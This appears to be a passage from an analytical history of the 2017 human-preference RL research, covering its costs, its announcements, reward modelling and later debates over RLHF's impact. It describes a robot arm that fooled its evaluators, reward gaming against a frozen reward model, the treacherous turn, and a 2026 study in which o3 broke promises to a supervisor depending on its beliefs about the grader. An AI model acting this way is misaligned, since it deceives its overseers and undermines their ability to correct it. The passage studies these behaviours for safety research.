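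Someone has to remain available throughout training because of the difficulty with reusing old labels that Christiano had described in *Efficient feedback*. The Atari system trained its predictor on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers would not outweigh new ones. It asks questions less often as training goes on, which limits the work people have to do, but Leike said the team still wanted to know how much feedback is needed and when an agent should ask for more.

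### The cost of an Atari run

Christiano and colleagues estimated the total cost in a footnote. Training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Giving 5,000 answers took roughly five hours, which came to about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would soon bring little benefit, since computing already cost nearly as much as the people. Halving the number of answers, for example, would save $18 out of $61.

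The estimate covers one successful run and leaves out the work of recruiting contractors and writing their instructions. Even so, it is strong evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that human feedback was impractical, because the labour bill could be several times higher and still be small for a research project.

The low cost, however, depends on asking questions that people can answer at a glance. Five hours for 5,000 answers is 3.6 seconds each. At the same wage, 5,000 answers would cost about $3,000 if each took five minutes, and about $36,000 if each took an hour. Christiano had imagined spending even longer than that on Hugh's harder decisions.

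## How the authors explained the work in 2017 and afterwards

Much of the 2017 paper is about reducing the amount of human feedback that training requires, but both laboratories began their public announcements of the work with safety.

### The two announcements

In DeepMind's post of 12 June 2017, Leike and colleagues described safety as a problem of communicating to a system what people want it to do and what they don't. OpenAI followed on 13 June with a post by Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, who was not an author of the paper. They wrote that one step towards safe AI was to remove the need for people to write goal functions. Both groups warned, in nearly the same words, that a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour.

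Leike and colleagues gave more attention to the person providing the feedback. They wrote that somebody without technical experience could teach the agent and correct bad behaviour during training, which they considered crucial for any safety system. OpenAI's post has more on what the reward predictor had learned. Its animations of Atari games include a bar showing the system's prediction of how much a human evaluator would approve of the agent's current behaviour, which is close to the rating that Arthur predicts in Christiano's essays. The OpenAI team concluded from these bars that the agents had learned to value oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest and to recover from crashes in Enduro.

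DeepMind was blunter about poor results in its post, writing that the method failed to work at all in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout. That is harsher than the paper, at least for Breakout, where agents trained on a program's perfect answers improved a great deal. OpenAI wrote of "strong and sometimes superhuman performance" in many environments and named no game where the method failed.

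DeepMind's claims about how much feedback was needed, and from whom, don't fit the experiments well. Leike and colleagues wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert can be enough, "including" for new behaviours such as the backflip. According to the paper, its authors gave the backflip feedback themselves, which took up to an hour. The 30 minutes matches the quickest of the standard tasks, most of which contractors judged. The evidence that non-experts can teach an agent therefore comes from tasks where they followed written instructions, not from the backflip.

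The post also says that a person reviews only about 0.1 percent of the agent's behaviour. For the backflip, 900 pairs of one- to two-second clips total 30 minutes to an hour of video, or about 1 percent of the agent's 70 hours of experience. The share for an Atari run is roughly half a percent. Both shares are several times larger than DeepMind's figure.

Both teams next wanted to reduce the amount of feedback, and Leike and colleagues also hoped to let people give it in ordinary language. OpenAI announced that the two organisations would continue to work together on topics "that touch on long-term AI safety", and invited readers to apply for jobs on its safety team.

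### The robot arm that only seemed to grasp

Each post shows one failure in a short video. DeepMind's shows the endless Pong volleys that occurred when feedback stopped early in training. OpenAI's shows a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it was holding it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

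OpenAI described this as a policy that tricks the evaluators, but nothing in the post suggests that the agent had any notion of an evaluator. A hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, so the evaluators presumably preferred those clips, and training made the movement more common.

The two failures need different remedies. In Pong, anyone watching could see that the agent never won a point, so asking evaluators more questions would have corrected the reward predictor. With the arm, more questions about video from the same camera would have made things worse, because the evaluators' answers were wrong. Somebody had to notice that the arm was only appearing to grasp the object, and then find a better way to display the scene. The white lines helped evaluators judge depth, but would not help with anything else they couldn't see.

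This was a small and harmless case of an agent learning to do what looks good to its overseer, which Christiano had worried about since his first essays. It also suggests that a badly placed camera is enough to cause the problem, even when the agent isn't cleverer than its overseer.

### What the press made of it

In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, Amodei said that the results were so far limited to very simple environments, but that the approach might one day help with driving, organising events, writing or technical support, where the reward is hard to quantify. To save human time, he suggested semi-supervised learning, or richer feedback than a choice between two clips. People might comment in words or point to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

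Other coverage was more dramatic. In *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion*, Patel presented the paper as an attempt to keep autonomous systems from rebelling. None of the experiments concerns rebellion, and Amodei had wanted his colleagues in machine learning to stop thinking of AI safety in those terms. In December, Fortune (2017) mentioned the joint algorithm in an article on DeepMind's tests of whether learning systems stray from safe behaviour.

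### Amodei's case for studying present-day systems

Amodei gave a fuller explanation in early July, which Jeff Kaufman recorded in his notes on their talk, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei divided intelligence into three parts: predicting the environment, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals. He said most research had gone into the first two because many hard problems, such as winning at Go or recognising handwriting, had simple goals. Neglecting goals mainly limited the uses of learning systems for the time being, but he thought it could become dangerous if prediction and action got far ahead. Researchers might then reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's, with little practice in specifying what it should do. He offered the preferences paper as an example of the work he wanted more of, though "only a step".

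Kaufman asked why this work needed people with altruistic motives, since companies also want their systems to do as they are told. Amodei replied that such research is useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so companies tend to invest too little in it. He added that there were far more promising research directions than researchers, so what got done depended heavily on what individual researchers cared about.

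Amodei told Wiblin that an AGI with the wrong objective could fail in the same way as a simple agent playing a video game, but that the AGI would have to be more reliable. He estimated that self-driving cars had been 99.9 percent safe for almost a decade and still needed to reach 99.999 percent. An AGI would act in a much wider range of situations than a car, and an error in managing the economy, for example, could take a long time to undo. Amodei rejected the view that disaster was the default outcome. He thought there might well be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as AGI approached, and he compared his work to installing a fire alarm.

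Wiblin also asked whether such concerns might delay something very useful. Amodei answered that he was not trying to slow AI down and that his work might even speed it up "a little bit".

### Reward modelling as a research programme

In 2018, the three DeepMind authors and others set out a larger plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They renamed the reward predictor a reward model, and hoped that learning one would be a "one-stop solution" for a class of safety problems, such as agents resisting being switched off or causing damage unrelated to their task. If people dislike such behaviour and the model learns this accurately, the agent has no incentive to behave that way.

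The plan assumes that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The paper supports the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Given a map of roads between towns, it is quick to check that a proposed round trip visits every town exactly once, but finding such a trip can be very hard.

Some tasks are hard for people to judge, however. To rate an agent that writes fantasy novels, a user would have to read each novel. Leike and his co-authors therefore proposed first training assistant agents on narrower jobs, such as summarising the plot or checking the grammar, and having them help the user judge the novels. They called repeating this with harder and harder tasks "recursive reward modelling" and described it as a form of iterated amplification. They left open whether the assistants' mistakes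 would add up from one stage to the next.

They also stated that the plan might fail and that carrying it out would not guarantee aligned agents. They called reward gaming, in which the agent exploits errors in the reward model, "possibly the greatest weakness". They reproduced an example from Atari in which researchers took a fully trained reward model, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. So even after a reward model had trained one agent successfully, it was unsafe to train another on it without new human answers.

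The robot arm is also a problem for the second assumption. Judging a grasp was easier than performing one, but the evaluators still got it wrong, and the plan requires judgements that are accurate as well as easy.

### Christiano's account in 2023

By January 2023, OpenAI had used RLHF in training ChatGPT, and some people concerned with AI safety thought the research had done more harm than good. Christiano defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He still thought, as he had in 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it on those evaluations. He also still expected simple versions of this to run into difficulties, perhaps fatal ones, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well until it could overpower its supervisors, then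 act too fast for them to respond. Researchers call the second problem a treacherous turn.

He had built a simple version anyway, to draw in researchers who ignored those difficulties because they thought human evaluation was too expensive. The remedies that interested him, such as iterated amplification, also rely on learning from expensive evaluations, so they could not be built until the basic method worked. He wrote that it is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw in a method nobody has implemented. A working system would also show which predicted flaws were real, and he thought the safety community was "taking weak arguments too seriously".

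This fits his plans at the time, which were to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he had expected. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, tried the method on an older kind of language model, but the results were not promising enough for them to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, started a larger team in 2018, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

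Christiano was writing more than five years later to defend work that others were attacking. But his slides from January 2017 already treat learning from human feedback as one part of a larger scheme, so he did not later invent the idea that it was a first step. His account of what other researchers believed before 2017 is harder to check and rests mostly on his memory.

The post also addresses the objection that RLHF hides problems by producing models whose bad behaviour looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that they could make such failures easier to study by deliberately giving a model a weak overseer and having a stronger one check the results. He conceded that it would be a powerful objection if no approach based on human evaluation could work. He thought the existing arguments made deceptive AI plausible, but could not justify 90 percent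 confidence in it rather than 50.

### The dispute over ChatGPT and the pace of AI

The longest argument in the comments was about the minor effect that Amodei had mentioned in 2017. Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

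Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 was released, and that a model trained to imitate good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Both sides looked for evidence in OpenAI's other models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and RL. Christiano had seen comparisons of the two that suggested a real but modest improvement. This is weak evidence for either side, because the models may have differed in other ways. Both models also depended on human ratings, so comparing them could at most show what the reward model and RL added.

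Habryka pointed instead to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. He called it economically unviable because it behaved so badly, and he had read a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. A third suggested that RLHF might matter more for preventing terrible answers than for producing good ones, and that companies care a lot about preventing terrible answers when they decide whether to release a product.

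They also disagreed about whether somebody else would have developed RLHF. Christiano was sure of it. He said that John Schulman, an RL specialist at OpenAI whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if somebody had argued forcefully that he should. He claimed that no capabilities-focused lab apart from OpenAI and Anthropic had set up RLHF by then, and he didn't count Anthropic because it employed many of the same people. He added that people who worked on RLHF had told him it would probably not happen without them, which he found hard to reconcile with the claim that it was inevitable.

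Christiano answered that RLHF was always going to happen, and that doing it early, before it mattered commercially, meant work on the next steps could begin sooner. But he admitted that those next steps, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, had needed models about a hundred times larger than he expected. He could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, and it seems to weaken his case more than Habryka's points about ChatGPT do.

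Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on the numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano, who had assumed a narrower definition of AI investment, said he could probably accept this. He thought such an increase might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that ChatGPT's release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He guessed that money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. He also allowed for a small chance that the race between companies would matter far more.

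In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period. Over four years, 0.3 percent is about four days. This estimate covers only his contribution, whereas the estimates in weeks cover the release of ChatGPT. Habryka thought RLHF accounted for half of ChatGPT's effect. If so, his figures imply at least four to eight weeks for RLHF, of which the 2017 paper is only a part.

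Both men said that all of these are guesses. One commenter doubted the initial assumption that four large companies had each invested $50 billion in AI that year, since each would then have been paying for about 55,000 people to work on it, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. The difference between four weeks and sixteen comes mostly from Habryka's multiplier and his allowance for a race, and neither man had data on these.

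### Evidence from 2026 on pleasing the grader

Christiano had hoped that working systems would show which flaws were real. One possible flaw is that training rewards a model for satisfying whoever scores it, whatever its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in early and late versions of OpenAI's language model o3, taken from a single RL run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents in which the two are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing,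 and 9 percent after training on those in which it rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In this run, RL made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The run was meant to improve o3's capabilities, and the documents described an automated grader, whereas the 2017 system learned from people's choices between clips. The agents of 2017 also could not read or reason about their grader, as o3 can. For that reason Højmark and colleagues do not count the CoastRunners boat as reward-seeking, and the same presumably applies to the robot arm.
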